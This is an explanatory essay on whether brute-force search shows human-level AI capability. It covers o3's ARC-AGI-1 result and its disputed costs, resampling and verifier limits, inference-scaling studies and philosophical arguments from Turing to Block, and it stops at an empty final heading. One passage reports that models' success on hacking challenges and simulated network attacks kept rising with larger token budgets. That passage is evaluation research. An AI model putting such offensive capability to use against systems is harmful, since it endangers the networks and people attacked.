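# Brute-force performance as evidence of human-level capability, and the dispute over falling compute costs

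## The o3 result of December 2024 and what was disputed about it

Brute force means finding an answer by trying very many candidates with little knowledge of which are promising, as a thief does when trying every combination on a bicycle lock. Most real programs use some information about where to look, so brute force is a matter of degree. For decades, machines have matched people at particular tasks partly by brute force, and people have argued for about as long over what this proves. Some hold that only the result counts, while others hold that how a system gets its answers determines what it can do once the task changes. Large-scale computation is expensive but keeps getting cheaper, so an objection about cost may not last.

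Both disputes applied to one result at the end of 2024. On 20 December OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced o3, a language model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs puzzle tests for AI systems, reported an unreleased preview version's scores on a set of 100 puzzles. It scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of that year, had scored 5%, and o1, o3's direct predecessor, about 32% at best.

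### What an ARC puzzle asks

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark in 2019. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems with each other and with people. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*, Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill from very little information, because the AI of the time did well on narrow tasks and poorly on unfamiliar ones.

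*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the puzzle format. The solver sees two or more pairs of grids, most often three. Each grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell takes one of ten values, which people see as colours. A hidden rule, different for every puzzle, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has two attempts to build the second. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only notions that children have by about the age of four: that objects hold together, that one thing can be inside another, and how to count.

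One puzzle that o3 failed to solve even with 1,024 attempts has single blue squares and some coloured rectangles. The software developer Simon Willison thought it was obvious that the rule was to draw a line between the blue squares and turn every rectangle it crosses blue (Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*).

Human scores on ARC-AGI-1 depend on who is tested and on which puzzles. Two testers who took the private set scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every puzzle. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), cites an earlier estimate of about 85% for the average person, on puzzles from the easier training set. o3's 87.5% is just above that estimate and well below the two testers' scores, but neither comparison uses the 100 puzzles that o3 attempted. "Human-level" has a definite meaning only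 when both the class of tasks and the group of people are specified. It is defensible, if a little loose, to say that o3 matched the average person on ARC-AGI-1, but no score on this benchmark alone could establish the much larger claim that it reasoned at a human level.

### What o3 did

Training compute is the computation used to build a model, and inference compute is the computation used each time the finished model runs. Mitchell explains that systems divide the two very differently. A network that reads handwriting needs a lot of computation for training but very little to recognise a new character. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov, had no training but did an enormous amount of computation at every move. The o3 model needs a lot of both training and inference compute.

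Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly three-quarters of an English word, and companies charge for them by the token. A sample is one complete attempt at a task. OpenAI had o3 produce several samples for each puzzle and, as Mitchell understood the procedure, took the answer that came up most often. ARC Prize's current figures for the 100 puzzles are these:

| Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens, all puzzles | Minutes per puzzle | Estimated cost per puzzle |
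|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 1.3 | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 13.8 | $4,560 |

Dividing the tokens by the number of attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both rows. In the more expensive setting, o3 therefore made about 170 times as many attempts without reasoning longer in each one, and the extra attempts raised its score by another 12 percentage points.

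OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version of o3 on 300 of the 400 public training puzzles. This broke no rule, since those puzzles are meant for training. But ARC Prize had no version to test that had not been trained on them, so it could not say how much of the score came from training on puzzles in the same format.

### What the run cost

The dollar figures require more caution than the scores. OpenAI never sold the preview model, so it had no price, and every cost figure is a token count multiplied by an assumed price.

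The first assumption implied a price of about $60 per million tokens, or $20 per puzzle for six samples. ARC Prize gave no cost for 1,024 samples because OpenAI had not settled its pricing, so Willison made a rough estimate. Six samples on each of the 400 public puzzles had cost $6,677. The larger setting used about 172 times as much computation, which would cost roughly $1.15 million, or a little under $3,000 per puzzle.

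In March 2025 ARC Prize began basing its cost estimate on the price of o1-pro, an OpenAI model which was on sale and cost ten times as much per token as the previous basis. This raised the estimate for 1,024 samples to around $30,000 per puzzle, a figure that Tom's Guide reported to general readers in *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*. In December 2025 ARC Prize changed the basis again, to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens.

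ARC Prize had also paid people roughly $5 per puzzle to solve them, so dividing the system's cost per puzzle by a person's pay gives a cost ratio.

| Date of estimate | Assumed price per million tokens | Six samples | 1,024 samples | Cost ratio at 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | about $3,000 | about 600 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | $200 | about $30,000 | about 6,000 |
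| December 2025 | $80 | $26 | $4,560 | about 900 |

(ARC Prize's row for six samples on the public puzzles still shows $167 each, which is the o1-pro rate, so that row does not compare with the others.)

The puzzles, tokens and answers stayed the same throughout these revisions, so neither the jump in estimated cost in March 2025 nor the drop in December 2025 is evidence that the price of computation changed. The revisions do show that the cost of this result is uncertain by a factor of about ten. Even on the lowest of the three estimates, the larger setting cost hundreds of times a person's fee. The six-sample setting, at $20 or $26, was within a factor of about five of human pay from the start.

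The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 did not match the December result. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed it was a different model, with less inference compute. It scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium, and on high it often returned no answer. Unlike the December model, it had not been trained directly on ARC puzzles, so it's hard to tell how much of the drop from 75.7% came from the smaller compute budget and how much from the lack of that training.

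### How people read the result

Chollet, who wrote ARC Prize's announcement, called the result "a genuine breakthrough". He denied that it was only a matter of brute force, arguing that nobody could have got these scores by giving GPT-4 more computation. The record of brute-force search on ARC-AGI-1 gives his argument some support. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, reached about 20% by searching blindly through combinations of hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and Chollet put the ceiling for this method at around 50%. A good part of o3's score was therefore beyond what crude search had achieved, but Chollet's estimate also means that up to half of the benchmark had never needed much intelligence.

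Chollet did not think that o3 was artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that can efficiently learn new skills and solve problems that nobody prepared it for. o3 still failed some very easy puzzles, and he expected it to do badly on the harder second version of the test (the released o3 scored under 3% there). He was relaxed about the expense. He admitted that the model was not yet economical but told readers to plan for it to compete with human work fairly soon.

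Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, was much less impressed. His January 2025 essay *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, published by Forethought, points out that OpenAI's charts of score against computation had a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each step to the right multiplies the cost. A straight line on such a chart means that the cost grows exponentially for steady gains, which Ord calls the signature of brute force. He acknowledges that refined methods can have exponential costs too, and guesses that o1 did better than brute force, though this was hard to tell from the published data.

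In April, Ord (2025) calculated that o3 at the larger compute setting wrote about 137 pages of text per attempt and 43 million words per puzzle, about the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. His ten-year-old could solve these puzzles in about four minutes, and the ARC Prize Foundation puts the average for people at about 30 seconds. Ord concluded that writing this much was "not how intelligence solves the puzzle".

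The figure of about 43 million words per puzzle is correct, since the model used 57 million tokens, but it applies only to the 87.5% score. For the 75.7% score, which used six samples per puzzle, the model wrote about 250,000 words per puzzle. That is still far more than a child would write to solve one, but most of the improvement over o1 was already present at that score. Anyone who dismisses the whole result as brute force therefore has to explain the 75.7% score, and the 43-million-word figure doesn't explain it.

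Mitchell had herself used the phrase "brute-force compute" on social media, but later partly retracted it. She thought "heuristic search", meaning search with an imperfect guide, was a better name because the model's training steers each attempt. It bothered her that the method went against one of the ideas that had attracted her to the benchmark, that an intelligent system should solve a new task without using many resources. But she most wanted to know whether o3 had grasped the concepts in the puzzles well enough to use them elsewhere.

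Ord's numbers were still being cited at the end of 2025, in the comments under *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025), a post on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Yarrow, who wrote the post under that name, had claimed that language models had made no progress on generalisation. When a reader brought up o3, Yarrow replied that the result had been exciting until the 43 million words became known.

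The reader gave two answers. The first was that o3 had to settle on an answer from its own attempts, rather than guessing until somebody told it that it was right. GPT-3 could have made a trillion attempts without arriving at the right answer. The second was that heavy spending at inference does not make an ability less general. We may fairly suspect that a system has memorised its training examples if it needs masses of them. That suspicion is harder to justify when a system needs masses of computation to solve something new, partly because nobody knows how much computation a human brain uses on the same puzzle.

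The answer about GPT-3 seems the stronger of the two. It repeats Chollet's point, and it counts against any account that attributes o3's result entirely to the number of attempts. The answer about the brain is weaker. As Chollet noted, a person solves an ARC puzzle on a few cents' worth of energy, so the gap in cost is real however the brain works. But a brain might carry out a vast number of operations using very little energy, in which case the gap would reflect the hardware and be weak evidence about the method.

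### Three claims

These exchanges contain three separate claims, which people tend to run together.

One view is that a system has a capability if it does a stated class of tasks as well as a stated group of people, and that the amount of computation it uses affects only the cost. The reader on the EA Forum defended something close to this view.

Another argument is that a system's method determines whether its success carries over to different kinds of tasks. A commenter in *o3* (2024), a thread on the forum LessWrong, made an early version of this argument within days of the announcement. The commenter took the cost of thousands of dollars per task to imply "brute force at extreme scale", a strategy that could work only on well-posed problems with solutions that are easy to check. On this view, the high cost is a reason to think that the system is searching where a person would understand,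 and so to expect it to struggle where there is nothing to check its answers against.

The remaining claim is that falling costs remove the objection. Many people made this argument to Ord, who had already estimated the decline in his January essay. If algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year and computation itself gets 1.4 times cheaper, the total cost falls about fourfold a year, and a thousandfold gap closes in about five years. Results on ARC-AGI-1 have so far favoured the optimists about price. A year after the announcement, DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* (2025) was already using o3's $4,500 per task as a baseline to show how much efficiency had improved, and models have since come close to solving the whole benchmark for a tiny fraction of that. It is less clear whether this answers the LessWrong commenter, because a search that works only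 on checkable problems is still limited to them when it becomes cheap.

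## How extra computation buys correct answers

A system turns computation into correct answers by generating candidate answers, scoring them, and selecting one to submit. Extra computation always produces more candidates, but it helps much less with scoring and selecting. The LessWrong commenter's doubt about problems with no easy check concerns these two steps.

### From blind enumeration to informed attempts

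ARC-AGI-1 is useful for comparing ways of generating candidates because people have tried so many on it. The blind search that won the 2020 competition strung together simple operations, such as flipping a grid or recolouring a shape. It tested each chain of operations on the example pairs and kept those that turned every input grid into its matching output. It then ran one of the remaining chains on the new grid and submitted the result.

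The number of possible chains grows quickly with their length. According to *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which Mitchell co-wrote, the runner-up program had 50 operations, which makes 125,000 chains of three steps and more than 15 billion chains of six. The program used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the better chains and varies them, instead of trying every chain, so even its search was not completely blind. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report that the best single entry that used enumeration solved 40% of the private puzzles, and that all the 2020 entries combined solved 49%. The 2020 winner wrote that the winning solution did not seem to bring AGI any closer.

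A trained model can make each candidate program much better. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, had GPT-4o write 2,048 Python programs for each puzzle and ran them on the example pairs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives his score as 43%, against 5% when GPT-4o answered just once. His score rose by a roughly constant amount each time he doubled the number of programs. ARC Prize estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues later tied that estimate to Greenblatt's method and a score of 85%, though the o1 post seems to tie it to blind search. Doubling Greenblatt's score would therefore take about 50,000 times as many programs and cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles.

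Guided search had a smaller advantage over blind search than one might expect. At the end of 2024 both scored in the 40s with comparable computation, presumably because it takes so much more computation to write a program with GPT-4o than to chain ready-made operations together. A larger budget alone didn't help much either. Entrants on ARC Prize's public leaderboard could spend about 1,000 times as much as those in the main contest, yet their best score was 53.6%, compared with 55.5% in the contest.

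Reasoning models such as o3 do some of their search inside a single attempt. In one long chain of reasoning, a model can propose a rule, test it on the examples and propose another if it fails. This is still trial and error, but each trial can build on the last. OpenAI also ran many samples in parallel, which added a second kind of search.

All these methods can be compared by p, the probability that any one candidate is right. Knowledge raises p, and computation produces more candidates. A method can fairly be called "brute force" when p is tiny and a huge number of candidates makes up for it. Since o3 reached 75.7% with only six samples per puzzle, its p must have been fairly high on most of the puzzles it solved. But each sample was long and may have contained many discarded ideas.

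### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1%, 100 attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
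|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If each attempt has probability p of being correct, a model needs about 1/p attempts for a decent chance of success, so a model that is ten times as likely to be right needs a tenth as many. If p is zero, no amount of computation helps, and the same is true in practice if p is one in a trillion.

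The formula applies to one problem at a time, and it gives badly wrong results when applied to a benchmark's average success rate. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran models up to 10,000 times on each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. (They used the same batch of N attempts to estimate coverage for a smaller number, k. If r of the N attempts are right, a random k of them include a right one with probability 1 − (N − r choose k)/(N choose k).) On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved 15.9% in one attempt and 56% in 250. With a 15.9% chance on every issue, it would have solved practically all of them in 250 attempts. In fact 44% remained unsolved, because the model's chance on most of those was close to zero.

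A benchmark mixes problems with very different values of p, so each tenfold increase in attempts tends to solve another set of harder ones. This is one way to get the nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis that Ord called the signature of brute force.

Repeated attempts greatly helped some weak models but not others. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000. None of the eight models in the Pythia family solved any of those problems, even with 10,000 attempts. Repetition was also sometimes cheaper than using a stronger model. The DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite with five attempts per issue, for $10.80 in total, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, solved 26.7% with one attempt per issue, for $51.

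### Recognising the right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but someone or something still has to identify the correct attempt. A project's test suite can do this for software issues. Brown and colleagues had no such tool for maths word problems, and found that extra attempts barely helped once they had to choose an answer. Coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When the researchers picked an answer by majority vote, or with a second model trained to score answers, success rose from 40.5% to 41.4% at best.

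A verifier is anything that decides which attempt is right or best. When right answers are rare, many of the answers that even a very accurate verifier accepts can be wrong. Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts all 100 right answers and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right about half the time. The proportion is the same with a million attempts, where it accepts 10,000 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones. More computation makes the verifier more likely to accept something, but it doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

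The chance that an accepted answer is right depends heavily on p, the chance that a single attempt is correct. With the same verifier, an accepted answer is right 92% of the time if p is 10%, but only 9% of the time if p is 0.1%. A weaker model therefore needs a more accurate verifier to be equally reliable.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same effect in real programs. They took two sets of simple coding tasks, each with a basic suite of tests and a much more thorough one. They used the basic suite as the verifier and the thorough one to find which accepted programs were wrong. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed the basic tests because they contained only whole numbers. Weaker models produced more false passes, and many of these models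 could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

They also asked how many attempts are worth making if computation is free but wrong programs do harm. When a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison. The first few attempts solve the easy tasks, so later attempts go to hard tasks, on which a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. For some models the best number was much higher when mistakes did little harm. The tasks were short exercises and the models are now well out of date, but the ceiling applies to a model of any age that is resampled until an imperfect verifier accepts something. Only a better verifier or a higher p raises it. A proof checker never accepts a false proof, so search in formal mathematics has no such ceiling.

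### Majority votes and o3's 1,024 samples

Without a verifier, one can still sample several answers and take the most common. Extra samples make this vote more likely to match the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose that a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and spreads the rest over many other answers. A vote over six samples picks the right answer about 60% of the time, and a vote over 1,024 picks it almost always. If the two percentages are swapped, a vote over six samples picks the right answer a little under 40% of the time, and a vote over 1,024 almost never does.

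Success by voting is much better evidence of what a model knows than success by retrying until a verifier accepts an answer. With retries, the model needs only some chance above zero of producing the right answer, since the verifier identifies it. Voting succeeds only if the model gives the right answer more often than any other, so the model's own knowledge must pick it out.

As the EA Forum reader pointed out, o3 had no feedback on which of its samples were right, so it did not reach its two answers per puzzle by guessing until one was correct. Mitchell's account, that the answers were chosen by majority vote, is likely but not established. If it is accurate, the 12-point gain over six samples came from puzzles on which the right answer was already one of o3's two most common, but six samples were too few to show it. That would be an inefficient way to solve puzzles, but it would not be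 brute force. If OpenAI instead used a trained scoring model, it could have selected a right answer that was rare among the samples, and part of the gain would be due to that model.

Later work suggests that a good judging model can beat a majority vote. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a solver for the harder second version of the test that generates up to 29 candidates per puzzle by reasoning in text, images and code. Judging models then read the reasoning behind all the candidates together and rank the best two. This solved seven more test grids than a majority vote, by recovering right answers that most of the candidates had missed, and judging made up only 13% of the cost. The system scored 72.9% at about $39 per puzzle, compared with 54.2% for the best single model. Land is an independent researcher, the paper has not been peer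 reviewed, and the benefit of judging could be measured only on the public puzzles. On at least one puzzle all 29 candidates were wrong, and judging did not help.

### What larger budgets bought in 2026

Recent models often work as agents that run code, read the result and try something else, sometimes for millions of tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has measured how budgets of this size affect performance. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, and the model could submit up to 999 answers.

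The models ran five times on every task under each of two conditions. In one, the model was told after each submission whether it was right (or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it had earned). In the other, it was told only that its answer had been received. A run ended early if the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback |
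|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | +5.3 | +7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 | +9.3 | +25.2 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | +8.4 | +12.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | +12.7 | +16.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | +12.7 | +15.7 |

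Gains are in points, averaged over the models. The larger budget clearly raised scores on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, although the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, and the newer models may have seen some of them in training. The extra tokens raised scores little on the two software benchmarks, where evaluators already allow millions of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July post on the same programme of work, measures from a baseline of 1 million tokens instead and reports a gain of about 25% on these two benchmarks by 10 million. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the limit.

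Scores rose most on hacking tasks. AISI gave ten models up to 50 million tokens on each of 71 short challenges, and all ten were still improving at the limit. About 8% of the challenges were solved only in runs of 10 million tokens or more. Another test simulated an attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably.

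On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Almost every run ended because the model was repeating itself, and hardly any used up the budget. The curve is flat because the models ran out of new answers, so it is weak evidence of what 10 million tokens of useful work would have achieved.

Feedback accounts for a good part of these differences. AISI found that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, as it can with code that either runs or fails. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools to test their answers, resubmitting raised their scores by 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was right and by 9.3 points when they were not. On TerminalBench, where a model can run a command and see the result, outside feedback made no statistically clear difference to whether it eventually succeeded. But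 feedback made no clear difference on HealthBench, where the models had no tools, and helped somewhat on SWE-Bench Pro, where they had them.

The 25.2 points came from repeated guessing, with feedback used to identify the correct answer. A person with an open expert question has nobody to say "wrong" after every guess. The results without feedback are also a little high, because McFadyen and colleagues measured coverage, counting a task as solved if any of the submissions was right. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro. A user who cannot check the answers should therefore expect worse results than these curves show.

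*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports a similar contrast within computer security. Larger budgets raised agents' scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, because they allowed more exploration, more commands and more chances to recover from mistakes. On BOTS v1, which tests the defensive work of a security analyst, extra spending did not meaningfully improve scores, and the top-scoring model cost less to run than some of the others.

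### One long attempt or many short ones

A fixed token budget can be spent on one long attempt (serial scaling) or several shorter ones (parallel scaling). McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt that used the whole budget with ten attempts that used a tenth each, counting a success if any of the ten worked. Splitting the budget raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61% and on HealthBench from 50% to 78%. On the other three benchmarks, it added only three to six points, and only when the total budget was near its limit, because a tenth of a small budget is too little to complete the task. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split.

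The chance that a marker wrongly accepts an answer also grows over ten attempts, by the same formula as before. The model that marked Humanity's Last Exam accepted about 0.05% of wrong answers, which over ten attempts could add at most half a point, far less than the 19-point gain. The marking on HealthBench was much noisier. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors there go both ways and cancel out. They do cancel out in an average, but the best of ten scores will tend to be one with an error in its favour, so some of the 28-point gain may come from marking errors.

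*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a paper by Jorgensen, Rivka Mitchell and colleagues at the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, examines why serial and parallel scaling behave differently. They studied long agent runs, and their full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. The overall success rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, much as it does with repeated sampling, but individual tasks followed a different pattern.

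The number of independent guesses needed to get a correct answer varies widely with luck. If each guess has a 1% chance of being correct, one series in ten succeeds within about 11 guesses, and another one in ten needs more than 229. In a long serial attempt, the number of tokens a task takes varies much less from run to run. Success on each task goes from rare to common over a fairly narrow range of budgets, and the overall line is smooth because it combines tasks that need different amounts. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart from just 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens, though it remained hard to predict which new tasks a new model could do.

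Ord allowed that some refined methods have exponential costs, and long agent runs look like one of them. If an agent needs roughly the same number of tokens each time it does a job, that number probably reflects how much work the job takes. It would be misleading to call such runs brute force just because their cost curve has the same shape.

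## The case for judging by results alone

For some people it makes no difference whether a long and expensive search deserves to be called brute force. They argue roughly as follows:

1. We credit people with abilities because of what they do, without looking inside their heads.
2. Machines should face the same standard as people.
3. So a machine that does a class of tasks as well as people do has the ability, however it gets its answers.

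Everyday practice supports the first premise. A driving examiner watches someone drive for forty minutes and doesn't ask how their brain manages it. But the examiner also relies on long experience of other people, which shows that someone who can handle roundabouts in one town can handle them in the next. Nobody has that experience with a new kind of machine, so forty minutes of equally good driving would be weaker evidence of its ability, even if we held it to the same standard.

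### Turing, McDermott and Sutton

The best-known version of the argument is in Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The questioner can bring up any subject, so the machine cannot rely on being good at just one.

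Turing considered the objection that a machine might do something very different from human thought. He granted that this was a strong objection, but said it need not worry us if a machine could still play the imitation game well. Some critics held that only the machine could know whether it was thinking. Turing replied that the same is true of other people, and that we politely assume they think.

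In May 1997, just after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, many commentators said the program showed no intelligence because it only searched "blindly" through millions of move sequences. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, argued in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that this was a fallacy. He reasoned that an explanation of intelligence has to build it out of steps that are not themselves intelligent, or it explains nothing. A neuron is as blind as a line of chess code, so if blind steps ruled out intelligence, they would rule it out in people too.

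When people told McDermott that grandmasters don't examine 200 million move sequences a second, he asked how they knew. They usually answered that grandmasters aren't aware of doing so, but he pointed out that we are unaware of almost everything that goes on in our minds. He suggested that a grandmaster's skill might come largely from comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. We call it insight when the right position "just occurs" to the player, but if we saw a computer check the same 10,000 positions one by one, we would call the process laborious.

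McDermott allowed Deep Blue at most "a little bit" of intelligence, because it could win a game of chess but could not recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. His objection was to its narrowness, which is a fact about results. Someone who judges by results alone can therefore still be unimpressed by a machine, if they look at a wide enough range of results.

He also wrote that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. The comparison was popular at the time. In *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, an exchange on a mailing list for humanities scholars, one contributor used the Wright brothers' aeroplane to answer the charge that Deep Blue "doesn't think, it reacts". It's a good reply to anyone who thinks that a machine must copy people to count. But "flying" is a word for a result,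 and the two sides disagree about whether "thinking" is one too. The method also affects where each can fly, since aeroplanes need runways and birds don't.

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), argued that researchers had spent seventy years building human knowledge into their programs. This helped for a while, but general methods that used more computation then overtook them. When deep search won at chess, researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of the game complained that brute force was neither a general strategy nor how people played. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and identified search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computation grows.

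Sutton's essay is about which research methods succeed, so it supports the argument from results only indirectly. It does show that people who dismissed a method for being unlike human thought have often underestimated what it could achieve. But the methods Sutton describes are more general than the systems built with them. Search worked in chess and later helped in Go, while Deep Blue played only chess. A buyer therefore can't rely much on the history of a technique to predict what a particular system will do next month.

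### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block published the classic counterexample in 1981, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two founders of computer science, had put forward a similar idea in 1956. Block began by improving the view that he meant to attack. A machine might get through one conversation by luck, so he defined intelligence as a capacity to respond sensibly to anything that the questioner might type, including all the things that the questioner never gets round to typing. He then described a machine with this capacity:

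1. Set the length of the test at one hour. People type at a limited speed, so only a finite number of conversations fit into it.
2. Programmers with unlimited time go through all of these conversations and store the ones in which the machine's side makes sense.
3. The questioner types a line. The machine finds a stored conversation that starts with this line, and prints the next one.
4. The questioner types again. The machine finds a stored conversation that starts with all three lines so far, prints the fourth, and continues in this way until the hour is up.

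The machine can talk about any subject as sensibly as its programmers could, but it only matches strings of text. Block thought that it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies was the programmers'. If he was right, the machine has all the right behaviour and no intelligence, so behaviour does not logically entail intelligence. One kind of inner working that doesn't produce intelligence is enough to defeat an argument whose conclusion includes the words "however it gets its answers", so Block could object to it without claiming that only one kind does.

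A defender of judging by results can make the weaker claim that a machine is capable, rather than intelligent. Block's machine does have a human-level capability if the class of tasks is "typed conversations of up to an hour". But in the sixty-first minute it has nothing to print, whereas a person carries on talking. So even when the claim is only about capability, someone who knows how the machine works can predict a failure that an hour of perfect results would not reveal.

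### The reply from size

Nobody could build Block's machine, and several computer scientists have argued that this matters more than philosophers tend to think. Hector Levesque showed why with arithmetic in *Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?* (2009). He imagined a person who knows nothing about addition and adds twenty ten-digit numbers by looking up the answer in a book. Each number can take 10^10 values, so the book would need (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

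A lookup table for addition would give the right answers without the skill, but such a table cannot exist. A much smaller book could exist that explains how to add the digits column by column and carry, and a person who learned it by heart would know how to add.

The number of possible conversations exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe just as quickly. Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, so each extra letter about doubles the number of plausible texts. By that estimate, there are roughly 10^80 plausible texts of 266 characters, or about 45 words. Block's table needs a reply to each of them, and it must also cover an hour's conversation, which is far longer.

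Stuart Shieber made the case in detail in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). In an interactive proof, a questioner becomes almost certain of a claim by asking unpredictable questions that only someone with the relevant knowledge or power could keep answering correctly. Shieber argued that Turing's test works this way once we add a limit on how much information a physical machine can store. Passing is then a statistical proof, with a chance of error too small to matter in practice. In a 2014 paper, he added that a large enough lookup table would also be too slow, because even at the speed of light, a signal from its far side would arrive too late for the machine to reply.

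Block anticipated the objection that his machine would be too large to exist, and answered that it needed only to be logically possible. That is a fair answer if the question is what "intelligent" means. But if the question is what a real machine's success is evidence of, a machine that could not exist is not a rival explanation.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson argues that, with no limit on size, a program that passes any given test of fixed length certainly exists, because a lookup table would pass. Anyone who wants to argue that computers can't do something therefore has to argue that no program can do it efficiently, meaning with resources that grow at a manageable rate as the problem gets longer.

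This reply saves the test, but results alone are no longer enough. Good results now count as evidence of intelligence only if they come from a machine of limited size, so the argument again depends on the machine's resources.

The argument also works only if the test is open-ended. Most benchmarks are fixed lists, and once the questions leak, a machine can get full marks on a list of 100 by looking up the answers in a table that fits on one sheet of paper. Even questioners who can ask anything often repeat common questions, and a model trained on trillions of words can store a great many stock answers. Success on a truly open-ended test is strong evidence that the machine works out its answers by some compact method, but it isn't proof, and it doesn't show which method.

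Success on new ARC-AGI-1 puzzles rules out a lookup table, but it doesn't rule out a search that happens to suit this kind of puzzle. A ten-by-ten grid with ten colours can be filled in 10^100 ways, so a solver cannot store the answers to new puzzles or find them by guessing grids. There are far fewer short rules than grids, however, so a solver can search through rules instead. The winner of the 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through rules.

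### How much computation a person uses

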